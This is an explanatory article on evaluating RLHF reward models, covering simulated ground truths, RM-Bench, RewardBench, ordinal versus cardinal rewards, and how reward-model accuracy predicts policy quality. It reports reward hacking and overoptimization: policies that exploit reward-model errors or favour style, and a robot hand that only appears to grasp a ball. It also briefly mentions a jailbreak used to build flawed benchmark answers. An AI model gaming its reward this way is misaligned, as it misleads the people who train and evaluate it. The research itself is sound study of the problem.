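Here RL stands for policy gradient training, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ therefore doubles both the peak's height and the value of $d$ where it occurs. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it on values up to 60,000.

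Experiments now commonly use an existing reward model as the ground truth. Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters, because human evaluation is expensive. They relabeled 80% of the training data in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, according to ArmoRM's scores and trained reward models on the new labels. They then used ArmoRM to score the responses of the resulting policies. A language model can serve as the judge instead. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on labels without a separate reward model, and used the policy's win rate according to GPT-4 in place of a gold score.

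### What the simulation assumes away

A simulated ground truth gives every response one fixed score, so any two responses can be compared, preferences can't be circular, and scoring a response again gives the same result. Labelers can't disagree about what they want because they all share the same reward. If the labels follow the scores exactly, as they did for Gao and colleagues, accuracy measured against the labels equals accuracy against the ground truth.

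The simulation therefore guarantees that a ground-truth reward exists and that labels track it, which are the two assumptions most in doubt when people provide the labels. It can still test the other two assumptions, that only the order of the responses matters and that the tested pairs are the right ones.

Experiments with a ground-truth reward can include some of the complications of human labeling, such as errors. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. In some experiments they drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. Two labelers with this error rate would agree on 55% to 66% of pairs, depending on how the errors are spread, compared with 73% for InstructGPT's labelers.

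The main result held even with this much noise. The highest gold score a policy reached grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. For the smallest reward model with best-of-n sampling, this curve explained 99% of the variation without noise and 95% with it. But the errors were independent and followed the same formula reward model training assumes. Aouad and colleagues leave testing with human preferences to future work.

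Simulations can also vary the preferences they simulate. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) used the 19 separate scores that ArmoRM gives for qualities such as honesty and verbosity. It trained policies on labels from mixtures of two scores, then tested them on five scores, three of which were not used in training. This tests what happens when preferences change, but only among preferences that ArmoRM's scores can represent.

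### Why the simulation is partly circular

The simulated ground truth is itself usually derived from preference labels. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which introduced ArmoRM, froze the network of an existing Bradley–Terry reward model and trained a new layer on top. Any bias the original model learned from its labels can therefore become part of the simulated ground truth. If that ground truth favors exaggerated style, as a strong reward model did in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, a policy that learns to exaggerate will appear to improve.

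ArmoRM's scores also often conflict with checkable answers. RM-Bench pairs correct responses with wrong ones, checking code with tests and math against reference answers. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists ArmoRM's accuracy on this benchmark as 53.1% for code and 57.5% for math, where guessing would give 50%. In some pairs the wrong response is deliberately longer or better formatted, which makes the test harder. Even so, an experiment that uses ArmoRM as the ground truth for coding prompts may reveal little about whether the code works.

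Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out the gap between labels and what people actually want. For example, a robotic hand learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. They also warn that their results may not transfer to people because reward models resemble one another. It may be easier to train a small reward model to imitate a larger one than to imitate human judgment. Both problems suggest that reward hacking against real preferences is worse than the simulation indicates.

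Researchers can partly check for such problems by repeating an experiment with a different reward model as the simulated ground truth. Razin and colleagues did this and got similar results, which makes it less likely that the outcome depended on a peculiarity of ArmoRM. It could still depend on a bias that both reward models share.

### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can provide the reference instead of preferences. It can compare the final answer to a math problem with a known solution, or run code against tests. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark by Frick and colleagues includes 2,555 prompts of this kind, with 32 responses each.

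But a response can pass the check and still be wrong. Shang and colleagues note that math checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread the answer, and that unit tests are always incomplete. For example, a function that should return a number's absolute value but returns the number unchanged will pass every test that uses only positive numbers. A checker can also reject a correct answer, for example if it accepts only "1/2" and the response gives "0.5".

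Lucky guesses can make up a large share of the answers marked correct. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of four-option questions properly and guesses on the rest. It will guess right on another 15% of the set, so 27% of its "correct" responses will lack sound reasoning. If a reward model prefers a careful solution with a mistake in the last line to one of these guesses, the benchmark counts that as an error. A person who wanted to learn the method might have the same preference.

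In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe that human judgment also enters the ground truth through the answer or test suite attached to each task. They add that many tasks, such as creative writing and open-ended questions, have no definite check.

### Pairs with a flaw by design

A third approach is to damage a good response. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer factual questions, then used a jailbreak to make it insert errors into its answers. Human annotators checked that the original was correct and the altered version contained an error, and the researchers dropped any prompt that failed either check.

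In one pair, the correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the altered one says it illustrates quantum entanglement. The rest of the sentence is identical. A reward model gave the correct version 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66.

When two responses differ only in an error, almost any reasonable reward ranks them the same way, because accuracy doesn't trade off against tone or detail. In RM-Bench, only the chat pairs work this way, and they cover roughly a tenth of the prompts. For code and math, RM-Bench samples several answers from GPT-4o and keeps one that passed a correctness check and one that failed. For safety, the correct response is a refusal if the request is harmful and an answer if it only sounds harmful.

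RM-Bench also tests whether style can outweigh substance. Each response comes in three versions (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting), and the benchmark compares every version of the correct response with every version of the wrong one. When the wrong response had a more elaborate style, a leading reward model in 2024 was right only 46.6% of the time. These labels do require a trade-off, since they assume that being correct matters more than any amount of detail, but that assumption is easy to accept for factual questions.

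### How RewardBench and RewardBench 2 get their labels

Many of the ordinary chat pairs in RewardBench compare a strong language model's response with a weak one's, such as GPT-4 Turbo's with Alpaca 7B's. Lambert and colleagues had people verify the choices, but a reward model could still do well on these pairs by recognizing the style of strong models. This is one reason Liu, Yao and colleagues used the same model for both responses in most of their pairs.

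The harder chat pairs include responses that look good but answer a slightly different question. The safety pairs resemble those in RM-Bench, and the coding pairs compare correct code with buggy code. The math pairs compare human-written reference solutions with wrong answers written by a language model, so a reward model might succeed by distinguishing human writing from machine writing. Such clues may help explain why ArmoRM got 97% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs but did poorly on math and code in RM-Bench.

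Malik and colleagues avoided human preference labels in RewardBench 2 because they considered them too subjective, and used a different method for each of its six domains. The last column shows the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average when they published the benchmark in 2025.

| Domain | How the researchers decided which responses were good | Score |
|---|---|---|
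| Factuality | Two language models judged each response, and both had to agree | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | A program checked a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% |
| Math | Majority vote among generated answers, then a check by hand | 77.6% |
| Safety | GPT-4o applied a rubric, then people checked every example | 96.7% |
| Focus | A language model rewrote the prompt so that the rejected responses would be off topic | 98.4% |
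| Ties | The researchers wrote questions with several right answers and checked them by hand | 81.2% |

The labels aren't equally reliable. Suppose the two factuality judges each err 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, only about 1% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If they share misconceptions, requiring agreement helps much less. For the focus domain, the researchers checked that the method worked but didn't check every example.

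The ties domain tests how a reward model scores equally good answers, which ordinary ranking accuracy ignores. "Red" and "green" are equally good answers to a request for a color of the rainbow, so the model shouldn't strongly prefer one. To do well, it must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones.

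The Skywork model scored lowest on precise instructions, where a program supplies the labels, and highest where the rejected responses are off topic by design. This may partly be because a missing constraint is harder to notice than an irrelevant answer. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), which grades responses with learned criteria, reports a higher score on precise instructions, 81.9%.

By June 2026, the top scores on Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects benchmark results, were 97.8% on RewardBench, 92.1% on RewardBench 2 and 96% on RM-Bench, compared with a best average of 70.1% in the RM-Bench paper. Some of the progress may be specific to the tests. Malik and colleagues found that leading models on RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, and they suspect that developers tuned some models to the older benchmark.

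### Which findings apply to human preferences?

Simulations are most convincing when they show that something can go wrong. If training fails even with a single, stable ground truth and perfect labels, better labels alone won't prevent the failure. The rise and fall of the gold score probably also occurs with human preferences, because it requires only an imperfect reward model and training that pushes the policy toward the reward model's mistakes.

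The exact numbers from simulations are less likely to apply to human labels. Gao and colleagues found that reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Those labels had no errors, so a reward model trained on human labels would presumably need more comparisons. Researchers also can't use a simulation to learn how often people choose the worse response, because they set that rate themselves when they generate the labels.

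Checkable tasks let researchers compare human labels with an answer key that doesn't come from preferences, and measure how often labelers miss mistakes. That rate may not apply to writing or advice, where labelers look for different things. A reward model's accuracy against the answer key also doesn't estimate its accuracy on human preferences, because correctly predicting a labeler's mistake counts as an error.

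When one answer in a pair contains a deliberate flaw, a reward model's failure is more informative than its success. A model that prefers the flawed entanglement answer is wrong by almost anyone's standards, but one that prefers the superposition answer has only avoided an error the designers thought to include. It may still misjudge two competent replies to someone asking whether to change careers. That pair has no answer key or planted error, and a simulated ground truth would rely on what earlier labelers happened to prefer.

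## What does a ranking leave out about the reward?

Ranking accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so a developer could double every score, or widen the gaps at the top of the scale and narrow those at the bottom, without changing the accuracy. A reward is *ordinal* if only the order of its values is meaningful, and *cardinal* if the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful too. Training a policy usually requires a cardinal reward.

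### Two rewards with the same order

Suppose a user asks what dose of a drug to take. The best response gives the right dose, the worst gives the wrong dose, and one in between refers the user to the package leaflet. The table shows two reward functions for these responses and the average reward of two policies. One policy always refers the user to the leaflet, while the other always gives a dose and is right half the time.

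| | Wrong dose | Leaflet | Right dose | Policy: always leaflet | Policy: names a dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second reward | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The two rewards rank every pair of responses the same way, so each has 100% accuracy measured against the other. But the leaflet policy is better under the first reward and worse under the second.

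Labelers compare one response with another, not with a gamble between two others. One could ask them whether they would rather have the leaflet response for certain or a gamble between the right dose and the wrong one. If a labeler is indifferent when the gamble has a 90% chance of the right dose, the leaflet response is worth 0.9 on a scale from 0 (the wrong dose) to 1 (the right dose). Whitfill and Slocum mention such lottery questions in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) as a possible way to collect better data, but leave them to future work.

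Whitfill and Slocum also prove how much of the reward matters for ranking policies. If a developer's preferences between policies are complete and transitive, and meet two further conditions on how they treat mixtures of policies, then some reward ranks policies by their average score exactly as the developer does. A second reward $r'$ gives the same ranking if and only if

$$r'(x,y) = a \cdot r(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0$$

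Because $a$ is the same for every prompt and only the constant $b(x)$ can vary, a reward gap of 1 has to mean the same amount on every prompt, whether it asks about a drug dose or for a birthday poem.

Ordinal labels can't supply this common scale. Suppose one policy fixes a medical error on one prompt, and another fixes the spelling on a different prompt. Two developers could agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which improvement matters more. Their error-free labels would be identical, so any training method would give both developers the same policy, which would be the wrong choice for one of them. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that no method can always find the best policy from ordinal labels alone.

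Such trade-offs occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a training run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) examines how much worse a policy can be when this information is missing. The paper treats training as learning which of a model's existing strategies to use on which prompts. It proves that, for any starting model and any training method, there are utilities for which even unlimited, error-free comparisons lead to a poor policy. The best achievable policy has a higher average utility by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

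This is a worst case, but Zhao and colleagues think the problem arises in practice for reasoning. Suppose a model can't tell in advance which problems are hard. Answering directly scores 1 on each of two easy problems and 0 on a hard one. Repeatedly checking its work scores 0.9 on each easy problem, because the answers are long-winded, and 0.8 on the hard one. Checking has the higher total, 2.6 compared with 2, but answering directly wins two of the three comparisons.

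### How gaps affect the trained policy

Gaps also determine what RLHF's usual training objective favors. With a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, the policy that maximizes the objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

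$$\lambda \ln Z(x) - \lambda \cdot \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy being trained, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Comparing two responses removes $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \cdot e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\lambda}$$

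With $\lambda = 0.5$, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better response by 7.4, while a gap of 0.1 multiplies them by only 1.2. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by ten, so adjusting $\lambda$ can correct the overall scale of the rewards, but not gaps that are wrong relative to one another.

Suppose the starting policy gives each of three responses a third of the time. The table compares the best policy under the KL penalty with best-of-n sampling.

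| Method | Rewards | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0, 0.9, 1 | 7% | 42% | 51% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0, 0.1, 1 | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| Best-of-2 | Either | 11% | 33% | 56% |

Best-of-n sampling gives the same result with both rewards because it uses only the order of the scores.

Policy gradient training responds to the gaps between scores even without a penalty, because the gaps determine which scores are above average. The average here is 0.63 under the first reward and 0.37 under the second, so the middle response initially becomes more likely under the first and less likely under the second. If training continued indefinitely with no penalty, both rewards would lead to a policy that always gives the best response, provided the model could learn to produce it. A model that lacks the information to identify the right dose can't learn to name only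 right doses, so naming one is still a gamble.

### When order is enough

Many rewards can fit the same labels, but this isn't always a problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proposes checking whether all the rewards that fit the data would lead to the same result in the intended use. In best-of-n sampling, rewards that rank responses in the same order all select the same response.

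Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, build on this. They call their goal *order consistency*, meaning that the learned reward $\hat{r}$ should order any two responses as the true reward $r$ does:

$$\big(\hat{r}(x_1,y_1) - \hat{r}(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0$$

The Bradley–Terry model is also trained to predict how often people choose each response. Sun and colleagues consider this unnecessary when developers only need to pick good responses. They instead train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response was chosen or rejected, without using the other response in the pair as input, and use the classifier's log-odds as the reward.

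Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley–Terry models in over 12,000 runs, using publicly available reward models as the ground truth. The classifiers generally did better and lost less when the labels contained more errors, while Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. They evaluated every reward model with best-of-n sampling, using 500 responses per prompt, and this method depends only on how the model orders the responses. The results therefore support order consistency when only the order matters, but don't show that it is enough for policy gradient training.

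Sun and colleagues also prove that high accuracy on labels guarantees some accuracy against the true reward, if labelers are more reliable when the gap in true reward between two responses is larger. The guarantee is weak. By their formula, a measured accuracy of 99% ensures a true accuracy of only about 60%, minus the share of pairs on which labelers are right less than about 97% of the time. Measured accuracy with human labels is often around 70%, and at that level the formula gives no useful guarantee.

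### Inferring gaps from inconsistent choices

Bradley–Terry reward models do learn the size of the gap between two responses' rewards from how consistently labelers prefer one to the other (73% agreement corresponds to a gap of 1, and 88% to a gap of 2). If labelers always chose the same response, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so the gap's final size would depend on details such as when training stopped.

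Inferring the size of a reward gap from labelers' consistency works if they are less consistent only because the responses are closer in value. Whitfill and Slocum give two pairs on which nearly everyone would choose the same response. The rejected response has an obvious spelling mistake in one pair and gives dangerous medical advice in the other. Bradley–Terry assigns both pairs about the same reward gap.

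Labelers' confusion can make the result worse. Suppose 99% of labelers reject the spelling mistake, but the medical error is so subtle that only 55% reject it. The inferred gaps are 4.6 and 0.2, so the spelling mistake counts about 23 times as much as the medical error. Differences in taste cause a similar problem, because a 73% majority gives a gap of 1 however strongly the people on either side feel.

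The inferred reward gaps also depend on the distribution assumed for the randomness in people's choices. Bradley–Terry uses the logistic curve, but Sun and colleagues point out that the normal distribution, used in the Thurstonian model, is a natural alternative. Under the logistic curve, 99.9% agreement implies a gap about 6.9 times as large as 73% agreement does, compared with about five times under the normal distribution. Ranking accuracy can't distinguish the two models, because both put the same response first.

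Most datasets contain a single label per pair, so the reward model must use similar pairs to estimate how often people would choose each response. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained this way can recover the true reward gaps with enough data, if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the reward changes smoothly between similar responses. They recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward, because small errors in probabilities near 100% become large errors in the gap. For example, raising the estimated probability from 99% to 99.9% increases the inferred gap from 4.6 to 6.9.

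### Asking labelers how much better a response is

Some datasets record the strength of each preference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have used labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Meta's Llama 2 team tried requiring larger score gaps for stronger preferences, with margins of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for four levels of strength. The HelpSteer2 team multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength. Both teams picked these numbers by hand.

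Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the size of the gap between adjacent levels from the data. Their reward models predicted the strength of held-out preferences to within one level about 85% of the time. But the grades are still ordinal, and in the version of the method that models labelers' choices, the distances between levels come from an assumed logistic curve, as in Bradley–Terry.

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for over 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's preference data. The payments were hypothetical. The labelers reported that naming an amount took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better response.

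Whitfill and Slocum argue that the answers contradict Bradley–Terry because the amounts didn't follow a logistic distribution. This argument is weak, since Bradley–Terry assumes a logistic distribution for the randomness in choices on a given pair and allows the gaps to vary across pairs in any way.

Their training experiments are more persuasive. In one, labelers judged two simple models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which they preferred overall. Training on the stated amounts favored the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts favored the preferred model 92% of the time.

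In a larger experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained one language model on the stated amounts and another on choices. The first favored the labelers' preferred response in 51.6% of held-out pairs, and the second did so in 51.1%. With each pair weighted by its stated amount, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Unweighted accuracy alone would not have shown most of this difference.

### What accuracy implies when errors are random

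With enough assumptions, accuracy alone can show how much of a policy's improvement is real. Wen and colleagues consider a reward model whose score $s$ is the true reward $r$ plus independent noise $z$, where both $r$ and $z$ have normal distributions centered on zero with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$. The correlation between the score and the true reward is then

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

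To find the accuracy, take random pairs of responses and plot the difference in true reward against the difference in noise, scaling both to the same spread. The points form a circular cloud. The true order reverses across one line through the center, and the reward model's order reverses across another. The angle between the lines is $\arccos \rho$, and the two orders disagree only in the two wedges between them. These make up a share $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of the circle, so

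$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

Wen and colleagues solved this numerically, but the exact formula follows from Greiner's relation. *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) gives the relation for Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently.

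The same assumptions determine how good a high-scoring response really is:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}\, s = \rho^2 s$$

If training or selection raises the average score by some amount, the true reward rises by $\rho^2$ times that amount. The rest of the increase in score comes from error, because a response can score highly either by being good or by having an error that happens to raise its score.

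| Accuracy | Correlation ρ | Share of the apparent gain that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 10% |
| 70% | 0.59 | 35% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 65% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 90% |

At 75% accuracy, the noise varies as much as the true reward, so half of the apparent gain is real. The policy can still get more than half of the possible gain. If the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, picking the best of four responses with a perfect reward model raises the true reward by 1.03 on average. The 75% model's picks score 1.46 above average on its own scale, and their true reward is 0.73 above average, which is 71% of the perfect model's gain.

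The table applies to true accuracy, not to accuracy measured against imperfect labels.

### Why other errors break the link

Under these assumptions, the true reward always rises with the score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose and then fell, so other kinds of error must have been involved. Wen and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling with different simulated ground truths. With one, the true reward barely declined as n increased, while with another it fell for nearly every reward model. Some of these reward models had similar accuracies.

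High ranking accuracy can mislead when a reward model's errors are rare but extreme. Suppose a model scores responses perfectly except for a random one in a thousand, which it scores above all the others. These misscored responses appear in about 0.2% of pairs, and the model gets roughly half of those pairs wrong, so its accuracy is about 99.9%. The chance that at least one is among the candidates is 0.4% with best-of-4 sampling and 63% with best-of-1,000. When that happens, the model selects a misscored response, which is on average no better than one picked at random.

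Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a related result for training with a KL penalty. If the reward model's errors are *light-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are very rare, weakening the penalty lets the best policy reach an arbitrarily high true reward. If they are *heavy-tailed*, some policies score arbitrarily high while being no better than the starting policy. An extreme score is then much more likely to come from an error than from an exceptional response. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future ones might not.

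A reward model's errors can also depend on the true reward. If a model scored the drug responses 0, 0.1 and 1 when their true values were 0, 0.9 and 1, its ranking accuracy would be perfect, but its errors wouldn't be independent noise. The formula would imply that all of the apparent gain was real, yet switching from the leaflet response to the right dose would raise the score by 0.9 and the true reward by only 0.1.

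### Measuring the distance between rewards

Instead of comparing only order, researchers can measure the distance between two reward functions. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) for tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot. EPIC first removes differences between the rewards that can't affect which policy is best. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the standardized rewards over a chosen sample of situations, and converts it to a distance:

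$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. When a chatbot gives a single response to each prompt, the first step amounts to subtracting each prompt's average reward. After that step, the two rewards for the drug responses have a correlation of 0.65 and a distance of 0.42, even though they rank every pair the same way. Rewards of 0, 9 and 10 would be at distance 0 from the first reward, because they differ from it only in scale.

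A small EPIC distance limits *regret*, the true reward lost by using the policy that is best for the learned reward instead of the one that is best for the true reward. This limit is much weaker if either policy often reaches situations that are rare in the sample.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that EPIC's limit on regret isn't relative to how much a policy could gain or lose in the environment. Their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances account for how actions change the environment, and are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. A small distance guarantees that optimizing one reward does little harm as measured by the other, and a large distance guarantees that some policy change would look acceptable under one reward but do substantial harm under the other.

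Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC. Estimating the distance was harder in a simulated robot-arm task with continuous movements. The estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.9 when it should have been 0, although the estimates still ranked the different rewards in the expected order.

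Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can rarely measure a reward model's distance to the ground-truth reward outside benchmarks. They suggest learning a stand-in reward from a large set of human data and measuring other reward models against it. A reward model's distance to the ground truth is at most its distance to the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance to the ground truth, but for human preferences the second distance is unknown.

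## Does accuracy predict how well the trained model does?

Researchers can test this by measuring the accuracy of several reward models, training a copy of the same policy with each one, and comparing the resulting policies. Studies of best-of-n sampling fairly consistently find that more accurate reward models usually pick better responses. For policy gradient training, the results range from a fairly strong relationship between accuracy and policy quality to almost none. Ma and colleagues call the mismatch between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy the "proxy gap".

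*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones did. Other reward models scored those language models, so it's unclear whether people would have agreed. In March 2025, Razin and colleagues cited three studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily lead to better language models.

### Reward models with different amounts of noise

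In a controlled test, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same language model, Llama 3 8B, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the simulated ground truth and the other nine as reward models, which gave 90 combinations. They measured a reward model's accuracy as its agreement with the simulated ground truth on RewardBench's response pairs.

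To compare policies, they calculated how much of the possible improvement each one achieved:

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average ground-truth reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimized with the reward model, and $\pi^*$ is a policy optimized in the same way but with the ground truth. If optimizing with the ground truth raises $J$ from 2 to 6 and optimizing with the reward model raises it to 5, the result is 75%.

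| Relationship between accuracy and policy results | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Accuracy accounts for about 57% of the variation in results with best-of-n sampling and 41% with PPO (the squared Pearson correlations). Reward models with similar accuracies sometimes led to very different policies.

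The last row of the table measures how well a developer would do by always choosing the most accurate reward model. For each ground truth, Wen and colleagues found where that model's policy ranked among the nine, took 1 divided by the rank, and averaged the results. The score would be 1 for always choosing the best, 0.5 for always choosing the second best, and 0.31 on average for choosing at random. By this measure, choosing by accuracy is much better than guessing, but it often fails to pick the best reward model.

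The experiment's choice of reward models probably makes accuracy look more predictive than it would be in practice. These models differ mainly in how much random noise their labels contained, and accuracy is most informative when errors are random, as in the Gaussian calculation. Reward models in actual use also differ in their training data, underlying language models and biases.

### Which test pairs predict best

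Wen and colleagues then changed the test pairs to see what would strengthen the relationship. For best-of-n sampling, accuracy predicted results best on pairs that matched a middling response with a poor one. For PPO, it predicted results best on pairs that matched a top response with a middling one. They argue that PPO, which they ran without a KL penalty, pushes the policy further toward high-scoring responses, so mistakes about good responses matter more.

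Taking the test responses from the model to be trained helped surprisingly little. With PPO, the rank correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.61 for RewardBench's original responses, a difference within the margin of error. With best-of-n sampling, it was 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the original responses.

Changing the prompts weakened the relationship between accuracy and results, mostly for PPO. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase test prompts or replace them with new ones of the same type. The more prompts it rewrote, the worse accuracy predicted PPO results, while rephrasing had less effect on best-of-n sampling. Accuracy on math pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on math, but only 0.15 with PPO results. The researchers suggest that different types of prompts influence one another during PPO, which can't happen in best-of-n sampling because the policy doesn't change.

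Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation from about 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n sampling and to 0.67 for PPO. With the total number of responses held constant, more responses per prompt were usually better than more prompts. But ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two. When the researchers instead fixed the number of comparisons and simulated labelers who made mistakes, the advantage shrank quickly for best-of-n sampling and was insignificant for PPO.

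### Policies judged by people

Frick and colleagues tested reward models against human judgments of the final policies. They chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench and had each one score 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they labeled the top-scoring response as chosen and a random one as rejected. They then trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one on each reward model's pairs, using *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which adjusts the policy's probabilities to fit the labels without using a reward model during training.

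Users of Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine policies and some untrained models. The trained policies scored between 1172 and 1216 on the site's scale, while the starting model scored 1178. The best policy would therefore beat the worst in about 56% of decisive votes. Four of the nine scored slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error. The policy trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters, scored lowest.

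Accuracy on human preference labels predicted these scores better than any other type of measure. The researchers report a correlation of 0.77 for their best evaluations. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories, such as math or difficult prompts, predicted results better than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. A reward model's ability to put 20 language models in the right overall order had almost no relationship with results. It can get such a ranking right on average while often misjudging individual responses.

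Accuracy on correctness labels, which come from checkable tasks, was a weaker predictor. The scores in the paper give a correlation of about 0.60 between a reward model's average accuracy on these labels and its policy's Arena score. But when Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for response style, the correlations for human preference labels fell slightly, while those for correctness labels didn't change. The human labels had an advantage because they also came from Chatbot Arena voters, who probably share some tastes in style with the voters who judged the policies.

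RewardBench scores correlated negatively with how well the trained models did. All nine reward models scored near the top of the benchmark, where the remaining differences are small and may partly reflect tuning to it, so the correlation doesn't show that doing well on RewardBench makes a reward model worse.

Nine models is also a small sample. If the models were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 would run from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers compared 12 measures in 12 subject areas, so the best measures probably did well partly by chance.

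### When higher accuracy stops helping

Malik and colleagues used a much larger sample to test RewardBench 2. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to questions from seven benchmarks in areas such as math, coding and general knowledge. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

The pattern was different with PPO, where accuracy helped to rule out bad reward models but not to choose among decent ones. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. The reward models with the lowest benchmark scores gave worse results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised the policy's average to about 60.

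A high benchmark score didn't guarantee good results. Policies did much worse when the reward model came from a different line of language models than the policy, or was trained on different prompts than PPO used. Even reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu, worked poorly for training Tulu. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model and apply it to their own policy, instead of using the published model directly.

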